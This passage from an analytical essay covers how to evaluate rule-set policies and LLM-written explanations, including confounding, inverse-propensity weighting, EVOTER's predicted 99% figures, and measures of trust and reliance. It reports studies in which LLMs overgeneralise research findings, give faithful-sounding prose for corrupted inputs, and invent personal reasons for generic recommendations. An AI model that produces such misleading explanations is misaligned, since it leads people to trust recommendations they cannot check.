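Even a precise success rate isn't evidence that the action helped. In the Swiss trial of support after discharge, 79% of patients in the programme avoided death and unplanned readmission, but so did 81% of the control group.

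Suppose that another 30 patients at the hospital met the conditions of Rule 1 but got a letter. If 27 of them stayed at home, both groups have a rate of 90% and the visits made no visible difference. If only 21 stayed at home, the rate with a letter is 70%, and the visits appear to raise it by 20 percentage points. But with so few patients, a 95% interval for that difference (Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals) runs from 4 points in favour of the letter to 39 points in favour of the visits.

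More patients would narrow the interval, but they would not make the comparison fair if doctors send nurses mainly to the sickest patients. Here are invented records for 200 patients who all meet the conditions of Rule 1:

| | Got a nurse | Stayed at home | Got a letter | Stayed at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 frail patients | 80 | 48 (60%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| 100 fit patients | 20 | 19 (95%) | 80 | 72 (90%) |
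| All 200 | 100 | 67 (67%) | 100 | 82 (82%) |

Both frail and fit patients did better with a nurse than with a letter. But patients who got the letter did 15 points better overall, because most of the nurses went to frail patients. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that something influences both the choice of action and the outcome.

One correction is the inverse-propensity estimate of a policy's value:

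V(π) = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = π(xᵢ)] × yᵢ / p(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Patient i had recorded facts xᵢ, received action aᵢ and had outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the patient stayed at home and 0 if they returned. The term in square brackets is 1 if the patient received the action that policy π recommends, and 0 otherwise. The propensity p(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that a patient with those facts would receive that action. The formula therefore uses only the patients who received the recommended action, and gives more weight to those whose action was unusual for patients with the same facts.

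Rule 1 sends a nurse to all 200 patients. Fit patients had a 20% chance of getting one, so each fit patient who did counts as 1/0.2 = 5 patients. Frail patients had an 80% chance, so each counts as 1.25. The estimate is

(48/0.8 + 19/0.2) / 200 = (60 + 95) / 200 = 77.5%.

The same calculation for a policy of sending everyone a letter gives 70%, so the nurse now comes out 7.5 points ahead.

This estimate, like a doubly robust one, works only if the records include frailty. If doctors judged frailty at the bedside but didn't record it, every patient would appear to have had a 50% chance of getting a nurse. The formula would then return the misleading 67% and 82%.

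The estimate can also depend on very few people. In this example, 20 fit patients account for more than half of it, and if one more of them had returned to hospital, it would have dropped by 2.5 points. If no fit patient had ever received a nurse, the propensity would be zero and the formula would have no outcomes from such patients to use. The hospital could still use a surrogate to predict what would happen, but the prediction would depend more on the surrogate's assumptions than on evidence about such patients.

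### Errors that the search exploits

Choosing the policy with the highest forecast can considerably exaggerate its benefits. Suppose 100 policies would each keep 70% of patients at home, and the surrogate's forecast for each one has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the highest of the 100 forecasts will be about 82.5%. A developer who picks that policy will expect an improvement of more than 12 points, but the policy will still keep only 70% of patients at home.

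The exaggeration may be smaller or larger than this in a real search, because the candidates are related to each other and so are the surrogate's errors. EVOTER's search for diabetes rules ran for 40 generations with 100 rule sets in each, so there were many chances to select one that the surrogate scored too highly.

Shahrzad and colleagues mention that one can choose more carefully by judging each candidate on the average performance of similar candidates. A rule set's high score is less likely to be a fluke if similar rule sets also do well. But this won't help if the surrogate overestimates a drug's benefit for every patient, because all the rule sets that recommend the drug will then look better than they are. Testing the chosen rule set on new patients would reveal such an error.

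### Equally good rule sets that disagree

A search reports one winner, though many other rule sets may be almost as good. Researchers call the collection of all nearly best models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models*, define it for rule sets S as all those with

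share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules ≤ θ,

where λ is the penalty for each extra rule and θ is the worst score they accept. Their experiments explored collections of up to 100 million rule sets.

One example from Ciaperoni and colleagues uses COMPAS, a set of American records for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The rule sets in the collection had accuracies between 56% and 65%, and the gaps in how they treated people of different races and genders varied widely. Nine percentage points is a rather wide range for rule sets called "equally good", but the paper also includes two with similar accuracy and very different results on race.

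Policies can have the same problem as those predictive rules. If the hospital could raise the age in Rule 1 from 65 to 68 with no change in the estimated results, whether a 66-year-old woman gets a nurse depends on which version the search happened to keep. "We recommend a nurse because she is over 65" is faithful to the rule, but it makes an arbitrary threshold sound like a medical finding. A more informative explanation would be that equally good policies give different recommendations for her.

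### Where the diabetes policy's 99% comes from

EVOTER's diabetes policy has the most impressive figures of any rule set in this literature. In the hospital records, 78% of patients went home and 60% were not readmitted. Shahrzad and colleagues report 99% on both measures for the best evolved policy.

Their original paper says that the recommended treatments "were predicted" to have these results. In a short 2025 summary, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen write that the policy "achieved" them, and put the historical rates beside them in brackets. The historical rates, 78% and 60%, were observed in patients, but the 99% is a neural network's prediction. A reader of the summary could easily think that doctors had treated patients by these rules.

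That network classified about 80% of its test cases correctly. The forecast isn't necessarily wrong by 20 points, since errors about individual patients can cancel out in an average. But doctors had chosen the test patients' treatment in the usual way, so the network's accuracy is weak evidence about what would happen if a new policy gave the patients quite different drugs.

Some of the recommended drugs are very rare in the data. Of the 101,766 hospital stays in the public version of the data set, 39 involved tolazamide, 13 involved the combination of glipizide and metformin, and one involved metformin combined with pioglitazone. Yet the printed rules for tolazamide and glipizide-metformin cover nearly every patient. If all patients had been equally likely to get glipizide-metformin, an inverse-propensity estimate would have to count each of those 13 stays as about 7,800 stays.

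The 99% forecast also stands out from the rest of the search. Shahrzad and colleagues report that the predicted share of patients who would not be readmitted rose from about 29% to about 49% over the 40 generations. The 49% is presumably an average over many rule sets, and it is lower than the 60% in the historical records. A policy with a 99% forecast may be a remarkable discovery, but the search could also produce one if the surrogate were badly wrong about a rare drug.

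The policy's goal also needs checking. As printed, the scoring gives a patient 1 point for no readmission, 0 for returning within 30 days and −1 for returning later, so a policy would score higher if patients who return did so within 30 days rather than later. This may be a misprint, but a reader told only that the policy "reduces readmissions" could not notice it.

"Achieved 99%" overstates the support. A more accurate sentence might be, "A neural network, which was right about 80% of the time on past cases, predicted that 99% of patients would go home and not return, but nobody has tested the rules on patients."

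### Summaries that claim too much

People changed "predicted" to "achieved", but LLMs often broaden claims in similar ways. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes. Given "of 20 patients who got a nurse, 18 stayed at home", an LLM might drop the numbers ("patients who got a nurse stayed at home"), switch to the present tense ("patients who get a nurse stay at home"), or turn the finding into advice ("patients should get a nurse").

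Each change seems small, but it extends a result from one group of patients to patients in general. For 100 medical abstracts, Peters and Chin-Yee counted how many texts had at least one such broad conclusion:

| | With a simple request for a summary | With a request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
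| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

The figure for the original abstracts was 20%. Asking for accuracy made most of these models worse. The Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals, so the tendency isn't inevitable in LLMs. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the LLM summaries as in experts' summaries for a medical journal's news service.

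A summary should preserve the strength of the original claim, and Peters and Chin-Yee measured how often the models' summaries did. They did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader conclusions, and a broad conclusion can be correct. They tested the models in early 2025 or before, so the rates may be different for current models.

Readers also have to supply their own numbers when a claim gives none. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) warn in *Generics in science communication* that different audiences may read sentences such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" differently. One ward manager could take "Nurse visits help older patients" to mean that the visits help nearly all older patients, while another could take it to mean that the average benefit is small.

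### Longer explanations and confidence

Extra text can raise readers' confidence even when a checker would find no exaggeration in it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested this with 179 people. Each participant read an LLM's answers to 40 academic or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers varied how certain the LLM sounded and how much it wrote. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest version had no explanation, only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

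People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and long explanations made them more confident still. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence rating 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none. Guessing would give 50%, and the difference between 54% and 57% could easily be due to chance.

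The LLMs had better information than their explanations conveyed. Their internal probabilities, which participants never saw, ranked the right answer higher 75% to 78% of the time. Participants responded to words about certainty, so Steyvers and colleagues looked at cases where the wording happened to match the LLM's internal confidence. In those cases, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, but their own answers were no more accurate, probably because few knew enough to replace a bad answer with a good one.

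The experiment used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, which are all old now. But the effect of length comes from how readers respond to it, and newer models write at least as fluently.

The remedy is harder to apply to a rule-set policy. An LLM that answers a trivia question has some internal measure of how likely it is to be right. When it only restates Rule 1, its confidence is about the wording, but the evidence about nurses is in the hospital's records. The LLM can match its tone to that evidence only if the hospital gives it the 18-of-20 figure or, better, the comparison with a letter.

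### Placebo explanations

If the mere presence of text raises confidence, irrelevant text should raise it too. Psychologists call an explanation with no real information a placebic explanation. In a 1978 study, Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had someone ask to go first at a photocopier. When the person had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed to a plain request, 94% agreed when given a real reason (being in a rush), and 93% agreed when given the empty reason "because I have to make copies". When the person had 20 pages, 24% agreed with or without the empty reason. People may pay more attention to reasons when more is at stake, which would be reassuring for hospitals, but the study used small groups and a small favour.

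Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, applied the idea to explanations written by LLMs. A statistical model forecast a household's electricity use for each of 60 weeks, and two LLMs, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, turned the SHAP values for each forecast into prose. The same two LLMs then served as the judges, doing five tasks with and without the prose and making 2,730 judgments in total.

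| Task | Correct without prose | Correct with prose |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how wrong the forecast is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, as part of a placebo test | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast would change if an input changed | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Notice that a forecast is unreliable because its inputs are corrupted | 30.0% | 15.0% |

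In the first four tasks the differences were too small to be statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the prose was useless. For the task with five earlier weeks, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.75 to 4.61. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, so the prose might have been slightly harmful or very helpful. Lukassen and colleagues set a standard for practical equivalence, which required 95% of the probability to lie in a narrow range around no effect. When they compared judges who had all the information, including the prose, with judges who had only the basic inputs and the forecast, 35% of the probability lay in that range.

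In the placebo test, Lukassen and colleagues gave some judges an explanation of a different week's forecast. Accuracy was 45.8%, about the same as with the real explanation or no explanation. Average confidence on a scale from 1 to 5 was 3.81 with no explanation, 3.90 with the placebo and 3.95 with the real explanation. The researchers conclude that the presence of text raised confidence, regardless of its content.

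The results only partly support this. The real explanation raised confidence by a statistically significant amount, but the placebo's effect narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). The difference between the two was not significant either, but that doesn't prove they had the same effect. In the first task, adding prose to the data had no significant effect on confidence (p = 0.62). All of these changes were small, at most 0.14 points on the scale.

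Lukassen and colleagues cite related work by Joe Shymanski, Jacob Brue and Sandip Sen, whose participants found placebic explanations of AI systems as satisfying as ones they could act on. However, people could be satisfied with an explanation and still ignore it.

### Faithful explanations of bad data

The result for corrupted inputs is the strongest in the study. Lukassen and colleagues altered the records of past electricity use so that cold weeks looked unusually low and warm weeks unusually high, and ran the forecasting model again. They then asked the judges whether each forecast was reliable:

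| | Without prose | With prose |
|---|---|---|
| Normal forecasts judged reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Corrupted forecasts judged reliable | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| Difference | 25.0 points | 13.3 points |

The prose made judges more willing to accept every kind of forecast, but the increase was much larger for the bad ones, so the gap in acceptance between good and bad forecasts shrank by almost half.

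The explanations accurately described how the model had used its inputs, but those inputs were nonsense, and the LLMs wrote about them as if they made sense. The same thing could happen at the hospital. If a clerk wrongly records that a 70-year-old woman has no earlier admissions, the policy will assign her a letter. An LLM will then explain that she has no history of repeated stays, and that explanation will pass every test of fidelity.

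The experiment is limited to one household, one way of corrupting the data and two LLM judges. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that people would be more easily reassured than LLMs, but they did not test this. A ward manager who remembers the woman from last month might instead notice the mistake at once.

### General recommendations with personal reasons

Prose can also make a recommendation seem to fit a person when nothing about that person influenced it. *How Prompting Shapes LLM-Generated Explanations for Recommender Systems*, a 2026 workshop paper by Oshchepkov and Tommasel, compared explanations for three systems that recommend music and films. Two used each person's past choices. The third recommended the most popular items to everyone, and did much worse. On the music data, about 13% of its top ten recommendations matched what listeners had played, compared with 37% for the best system.

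Explanations written from fixed templates reflected this difference. They scored about 3.7 out of 5 for the two personal systems, but 1.9 for music and 2.3 for films when they explained the popularity list. LLMs that also received a profile of the user raised the popularity list's scores to between 4.0 and 4.2, close to those for the personal systems. They did this by connecting popular songs and films to the user's tastes, although those tastes had played no part in the recommendation.

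The transparency scores are the oddest, because the explanations that gave a worse account of how the system worked scored higher. Those explanations linked the track to the listener's tastes and got between 3.4 and 3.7 out of 5, while the template for popular music, which accurately described the track as popular, got 1.0.

GPT-4.1-mini gave all these scores and also wrote the explanations in this comparison, so the study doesn't show that people would find the explanations convincing. But an automatic grader can evidently score an explanation higher because it hides the weakness of a recommendation. A developer who used such scores to choose a prompt would tend to choose the one whose explanations best hide that weakness.

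Every rule set with a default has a recommendation of this kind. The man of 64 with five earlier admissions gets a letter only because he matches neither rule. An LLM given his record could write that a letter suits him because he lives with his family, who can help him with his medicines. A ward manager would probably find that reassuring, although nobody has checked whether letters work for patients like him.

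## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The fourth premise in the case for prose explanations is that reading them helps people tell good recommendations from bad ones. Findings that people like a system or follow it more often are easily mistaken for support, but they don't show this. An explanation may reassure a ward manager, or change what the manager does, without helping the manager judge which recommendations are good.

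### Four things that can come apart

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as an attitude and argue that it guides people's use of machines too complex to understand fully. *In AI We Trust?* (2019) describes their definition as the most widely used in research on people and machines. By that definition, a manager who trusts the hospital's policy expects it to help patients when the outcome is uncertain and a mistake would do harm.

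*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) defines reliance as following or overriding recommendations, which is behaviour an observer can count.

Discrimination is the difference between how often someone follows correct recommendations and how often they follow wrong ones. A manager who follows 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones has a discrimination of 60 percentage points. Someone who follows every recommendation has a discrimination of zero.

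Trustworthiness is a property of the system or the decision and does not depend on how anyone feels about it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) ties it to a "contract", meaning something the system is supposed to do. The hospital's policy is trustworthy for the contract "patients with the same recorded facts get the same action", because fixed rules guarantee that, but it may be quite untrustworthy for the contract "each patient gets the action most likely to keep them at home".

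The same paper calls trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. To test whether managers' trust is warranted, a hospital could secretly swap in a worse policy during a simulation. If the managers stayed as confident as before because the explanations were just as fluent, their trust would be unwarranted.

Any two of the four can come apart:

| Pair | An example |
|---|---|
| Trust and reliance | A manager distrusts a sound policy but follows it because ten patients have to leave before noon. |
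| Trust and discrimination | Explanations make a manager more confident in the policy, but the manager catches no more of its mistakes. |
| Trust and trustworthiness | A manager trusts a badly flawed policy because its explanations are well written. |
| Reliance and discrimination | Two managers each follow seven recommendations out of ten. One rejects the three wrong ones, and the other rejects three correct ones. |
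| Reliance and trustworthiness | Managers follow a poor policy because overriding it means filling in a form. |
| Discrimination and trustworthiness | A policy is right 95% of the time, but nobody can tell which 5% of its recommendations are wrong. |

*Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) uses the phrase "reliance without trust" for behaviour like that of the hurried manager. Trust without reliance also occurs, for example when a manager trusts the policy but trusts their own judgment more. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate how much the results can differ between the two managers who each follow seven recommendations. If there are two possible answers and the system is right seven times out of ten, one manager could make ten correct decisions and the other only four.

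### Questionnaires and agreement rates

Questionnaires are a reasonable way to measure trust, but they predict behaviour poorly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' answers about trust and intended reliance with how often they followed an AI system's advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the answers accounted for only about 18% (0.425²) of the variation in behaviour. Even a perfect correlation would not show whether the advice people followed was correct.

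*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) found that researchers often used reliance as a stand-in for trust, or treated the two as the same thing.

The simplest measure of behaviour is the agreement rate, the share of decisions that match the system's recommendations. It includes cases where the person would have made the same decision anyway. Suppose a manager agrees with the policy on 90 patients out of 100, but would have chosen the same action for 85 of those 90 without it. The policy changed the manager's decision for only five of the other 15 patients.

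*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts only the cases where the person and the system disagree. By that measure the manager's reliance is 5/15, or 33%, instead of 90%. The drawback is that people have to record their own judgment before they see the recommendation. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many workplaces don't ask for this, and that people may cling to their first answer once they have recorded it.

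### Appropriate reliance

Many researchers try to combine reliance and discrimination in one term, "appropriate reliance", which usually means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that they classified the same behaviour in different ways. Suppose a manager plans to send a nurse, sees that the policy correctly recommends one, and sends a nurse. Ten of the studies took an approach that counts this as appropriate reliance. Another ten took an approach that leaves it out, because the advice changed nothing. These studies use two rates instead:

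- **Relative AI reliance:** when the person was wrong at first and the system was right, how often the person switched.
- **Relative self-reliance:** when the person was right at first and the system was wrong, how often the person held firm.

The remaining two studies looked at whether the system's influence helped or harmed the decision.

Some researchers call reliance appropriate whenever the final decision is correct, which makes appropriate reliance the same as accuracy. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They report that text explanations increased appropriate reliance when people judged used-car prices, but they found no evidence that people had become better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

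Rejecting wrong advice is also not enough to make the right decision when there are more than two options. A manager who rightly rejects the policy's advice to send a letter, but then telephones a patient who needs a nurse, has relied on the policy appropriately and still made the wrong decision. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes two hypothetical people who sort images into 1,000 classes and always know whether the AI system is right. With the system's help, one would be right 82% of the time and the other 55%. The difference can only come from the answers they choose after rejecting a wrong one.

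Guo and colleagues found a contradiction in the usual definition, under which the same people can seem to follow an AI system both too little and too much. People with AI advice often do better than people alone but worse than the AI system alone, which suggests that they should follow the advice more. But in some of these experiments, most of the lost accuracy came from accepting wrong advice, which counts as over-reliance under that definition.

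To resolve this, Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. In an invented example, the manager and the policy disagree on a group of patients, and for each patient one of the two is right. The policy is right 90% of the time for half of these patients and 30% of the time for the other half, where the manager is therefore right 70% of the time. The ideal decision-maker follows the policy for the first half and the manager for the second, and is right 80% of the time overall.

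| | Share of recommendations followed | Share of decisions right | Type of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal decision-maker | 50% | 80% | None |
| Manager who follows half at random | 50% | 50% | 30 points from poor discrimination |
| Manager who follows everything | 100% | 60% | 20 points from too much reliance |

The manager who follows a random half of the recommendations has exactly the right level of reliance but the worst results. Even the ideal decision-maker makes mistakes, because some good decisions turn out badly.

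### The same prose with two different policies

Accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right, seems to avoid these problems. But it depends on the system as well as the person. To see how, suppose the hospital chooses only between a nurse and a letter, so that anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation makes the right decision. These figures are invented:

| | Without prose | With prose |
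|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations followed (H) | 75% | 90% |
| Wrong recommendations followed (F) | 60% | 85% |
| Discrimination (H − F) | 15 points | 5 points |

The prose makes managers follow more recommendations of both kinds, and more of the increase is in the wrong ones. If p is the share of recommendations that are correct, then

accuracy = p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F).

For a policy that is right 80% of the time, accuracy without prose is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 68%. The other results follow in the same way:

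| | Accuracy without prose | Accuracy with prose |
|---|---|---|
| Policy right 80% of the time | 68% | 75% |
| Policy right 50% of the time | 57.5% | 52.5% |

With the better policy, 80 of every 100 recommendations are correct. After reading the prose, managers follow 12 more of the correct recommendations and five more of the 20 wrong ones, for a net gain of seven right decisions. These are increases of 15 percentage points for correct recommendations and 25 for wrong ones. With the worse policy, half the recommendations are wrong, so the prose does more harm than good. The harm and benefit are equal when 15 × p = 25 × (1 − p), where p is the share of recommendations that are correct, which gives p = 62.5%.

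The same text, with the same effect on the same readers, can therefore help or harm depending on how accurate the system is. Two researchers could observe identical behaviour and publish opposite conclusions if one tested a system that was right 80% of the time and the other tested one that was right 50% of the time. Real studies do differ in system accuracy, which Mishra and colleagues fixed at 75% and *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* fixed at 50%. Anyone interpreting these studies needs to know the system's accuracy before drawing any conclusion from a change in participants' accuracy.

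Unchanged accuracy can also mask a change in how much people rely on advice. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), one kind of explanation led people to follow more of both the correct and the wrong advice. The two effects cancelled out, so accuracy stayed about the same.

Accuracy also gives all mistakes equal weight. If following a wrong recommendation does three times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the prose does net harm even with the better policy, because following five more wrong recommendations counts as 15 against a gain of 12. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore describes over-reliance as an acceptance threshold that is too lenient for the stakes.

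Discrimination in percentage points has a weakness too. When someone follows nearly everything, both rates are close to 100% and the gap between them has to be small. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the ability to tell advice apart from the general willingness to accept it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI recommendations with two standard formulas:

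d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ × [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means managers are better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones, and a lower c means they are more willing to follow recommendations. In the example, prose lowers d′ from 0.42 to 0.25 and c from −0.46 to −1.16. If prose had changed only willingness, managers who followed 90% of the correct recommendations would have followed about 80.5% of the wrong ones, a gap of 9.5 points. So roughly half of the gap's fall from 15 points to 5 comes from greater willingness, and the rest from a poorer ability to tell the recommendations apart.

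### Confidence and false trust

A person's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often they are right. For example, 80% of the decisions they feel 80% sure about should be correct. But calibration doesn't guarantee discrimination, which is the ability to tell correct decisions from wrong ones. A manager who knows that the policy is right 80% of the time, and gives every recommendation an 80% chance of being right, is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which ones are wrong. Another manager, who gives every correct recommendation a 60% chance and every wrong one a 50% chance, could separate the two perfectly despite being badly calibrated.

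*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites an experiment in which some participants became more confident after making poor choices about when to rely on an LLM.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* defines false trust as the share of answers people accept as correct that are actually wrong. Despite the name, it measures judgments about particular answers and not a general attitude. With the symbols from the example,

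false trust = (1 − p) × F / [p × H + (1 − p) × F].

| | False trust without prose | False trust with prose |
|---|---|---|
| Policy right 80% of the time | 17% | 19% |
| Policy right 50% of the time | 44% | 49% |

Prose raises false trust with both policies, including the one where it improves accuracy. The difference between the two rows is much larger and comes entirely from the policies, since the managers follow the same share of correct and wrong recommendations in both. The researchers chose an accuracy of 50% partly because false trust is rare when a system is nearly always right.

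People can also reduce false trust by accepting very few answers. The researchers note that someone who judged every answer to be wrong would have the lowest false trust, although the formula would then divide zero by zero. A warning that led managers to reject most good recommendations could therefore still lower false trust.

### Whether following a reliable system is enough

One objection is that managers' ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones hardly matters if the policy is reliable. In the example with the better policy, managers became worse at this, but more patients got the right action.

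Berger and colleagues provide some support for this view. They analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. The AI systems were right 77% of the time, but when the system was right and a person's first judgment was wrong, the person switched only 34% of the time. In one task, telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, the system was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%. People performing so close to chance would gain from following the system more often, even if they couldn't tell when it was wrong.

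But this argument would also justify removing the person. With prose, managers using the better policy are right 75% of the time, while the policy alone is right 80%. Out of 100 patients, the managers correct three of the policy's mistakes and introduce eight of their own. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that a reviewer who can't tell correct recommendations from wrong ones does no better, on average, than the system alone. If such a reviewer follows every recommendation, the results are the same as the system's, so human review adds no check.

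Hospitals usually want a person to check an AI system's recommendations. Berger and colleagues note that society can hold a human expert accountable and expects people to audit what AI systems produce. They also note that the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight in high-stakes uses. However, a manager who approves every recommendation won't prevent mistakes, even if the manager can be blamed for them.

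A policy's accuracy can also change. If a fault in the records system starts deleting earlier admissions, a policy that was right 80% of the time might be right only half the time. Managers who have learned to follow it more readily would then make more mistakes than they would have without the prose.

The objection also assumes that somebody knows the policy is reliable. Researchers can calculate a system's accuracy because they choose tasks with known answers. A hospital can't simply count how many recommendations were right, because it sees only the results of the actions it took. Nobody has tested EVOTER's diabetes rules on patients, so nobody can tell whether prose that made doctors follow them more often would help or harm.

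## Experiments in which text restates a rule or a model's output

The experiments closest to the question use text about something that exists outside the LLM, such as a rule, a chart or another model's recommendation, so readers could in principle compare the text with the original. Most of these experiments ask people what they think of the text. Fewer test whether people understand the model better, and fewer still measure how well people make decisions or do a task.

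### What people think of the text

Albert, Balfroid and colleagues asked 25 AI researchers at a 2023 workshop to rate three explanations of the same film recommendation (*User Preferences for Large Language Model versus Template-Based Explanations of Movie Recommendations*). The first came from a fixed template, and might be that a *Hunger Games* film was recommended because it is from the 2010s, like *A Quiet Place*. For the second, an LLM reworded the template's sentence. For the third, the LLM received a graph of facts about films, including genres and sequels, and worked out a reason itself.

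Participants liked the graph version best, mainly because it was more detailed and more pleasant to read. But their ratings varied widely, and Albert and colleagues drew no firm conclusions from so few people. The graph also contained more facts than the template's sentence, so participants may have preferred the graph version for those facts rather than for the LLM's wording.

The LLMs often added information about the films that was not in their input, though it was usually accurate. Albert and colleagues suggest replacing film titles with placeholders to prevent this. Placeholders might also work for a rule set. If an LLM received Rule 1 as "IF A is at least 65 AND B is at least 2, THEN C", and a program filled in the real words afterwards, the LLM would have little basis for inventing a medical reason.

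Leng, Liu and Ruiz ran a much larger experiment, with 1,363 participants, for *Interpretable Recommendations and Parameter-Grounded LLM Explanations with Multi-Graph Attention*. Their neural network recommends restaurants using ratings and the links between users and between restaurants. For each recommendation, it shows which other restaurants influenced the result most and which features, such as bike parking, made them influential. An LLM then writes an explanation from these, and the system rejects drafts that mention any other restaurants or features.

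Participants answered a few questions about their closest friend's tastes. They then saw a restaurant recommendation for that friend, with one of four explanations or none, and rated statements about it from 1 to 7. These are the average ratings:

| Statement | No explanation | Similar restaurants | Friends' tastes | SHAP values | Network's own evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It matched the friend's interests | 4.77 | 5.47 | 5.48 | 4.83 | 5.82 |
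| The friend would click on it | 4.45 | 5.14 | 5.21 | 4.85 | 5.50 |
| The explanation increases confidence in the system | – | 4.73 | 4.76 | 4.73 | 5.35 |
| It persuades the friend to visit | – | 4.66 | 4.73 | 4.55 | 5.23 |
| It helps the friend understand the basis of the recommendation | – | 4.89 | 5.03 | 5.64 | 5.83 |
| It helps the friend evaluate whether to visit | – | 4.80 | 4.84 | 5.33 | 5.49 |

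The text based on the network's own evidence had the highest average in every row. Its lead over the text based on SHAP values was statistically significant in the first four rows but not in the last two. So people found it more persuasive, but not clearly more useful for evaluating the restaurant.

People rated the SHAP text well for explaining the basis of the recommendation, yet they thought the restaurant matched their friend's interests hardly better than with no explanation. Perhaps the text made them notice weak reasons. That would be useful if the restaurant was a poor match, but the experiment had no right answers to check this against.

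The wording may also have affected the results. In the example that Leng and colleagues print in full, participants first read that their friend had liked two casual restaurants that had chicken wings and bike parking and were suitable for lunch or dinner. The network-based text repeats all of these features, while the SHAP text mostly mentions others, such as takeout and free WiFi. The network-based text also ends with a sales pitch: "Don't miss the chance to savor a meal that fits your tastes".

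The sales pitch may come from the method. The system writes several drafts, and an LLM scores each one for six qualities, including persuasiveness and trust. Participants later rated the same six qualities. In a working-paper version, *Interpretable Recommendations and Parameter-Grounded Explanations with Multi-Graph Attention* (2026), Leng and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations differed in their evidence and sometimes in how the system produced the text. They therefore treat the results as comparisons of whole strategies.

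*Can AI Help Explain AI?* comes closer to isolating the effect of the text, because 128 people saw the same seven charts with and without text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. The charts explained predictions such as credit risk, bike rentals and faulty circuit boards. On a five-point scale, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 when the text was included, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. The increases were largest among people with the least experience of such charts.

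But the text contained more information than the charts. For the circuit board, the chart highlights a suspicious area, and the text adds that such charts raised inspectors' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on good and on faulty boards) from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study. The researchers had asked for figures like these in their prompt. Many people would trust a tool more after reading about that improvement, and one sentence under the chart might have had the same effect.

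The researchers also found that people whose sense of understanding rose more tended to gain more trust, which fits the idea that text builds trust by helping people understand. But both measures were self-ratings, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not measure understanding objectively, so participants may have felt sure of how the model worked and been wrong.

*Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* (Tec, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses an LLM to suggest several rules for the current situation and a trained policy to pick one. The LLM then turns the chosen rule into an action and writes an explanation. One task is to decide when to issue heat warnings from a limited supply. The paper's example rule is to issue a warning when the heat index is above 105°F and at least three warnings remain. An index of 107°F with four warnings left meets both conditions.

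During training, the policy earns the sum of two rewards, one for the results of its actions and one for how well the rule explains them, as scored by an LLM. A rule that protects slightly fewer people could therefore earn a higher total reward if the LLM rates it as a better explanation. Tec and colleagues report that a survey confirmed that the explanations had improved. They ask whether people find an explanation useful for understanding the system and whether it fosters trust, but an explanation could do both without helping anyone notice a badly timed warning.

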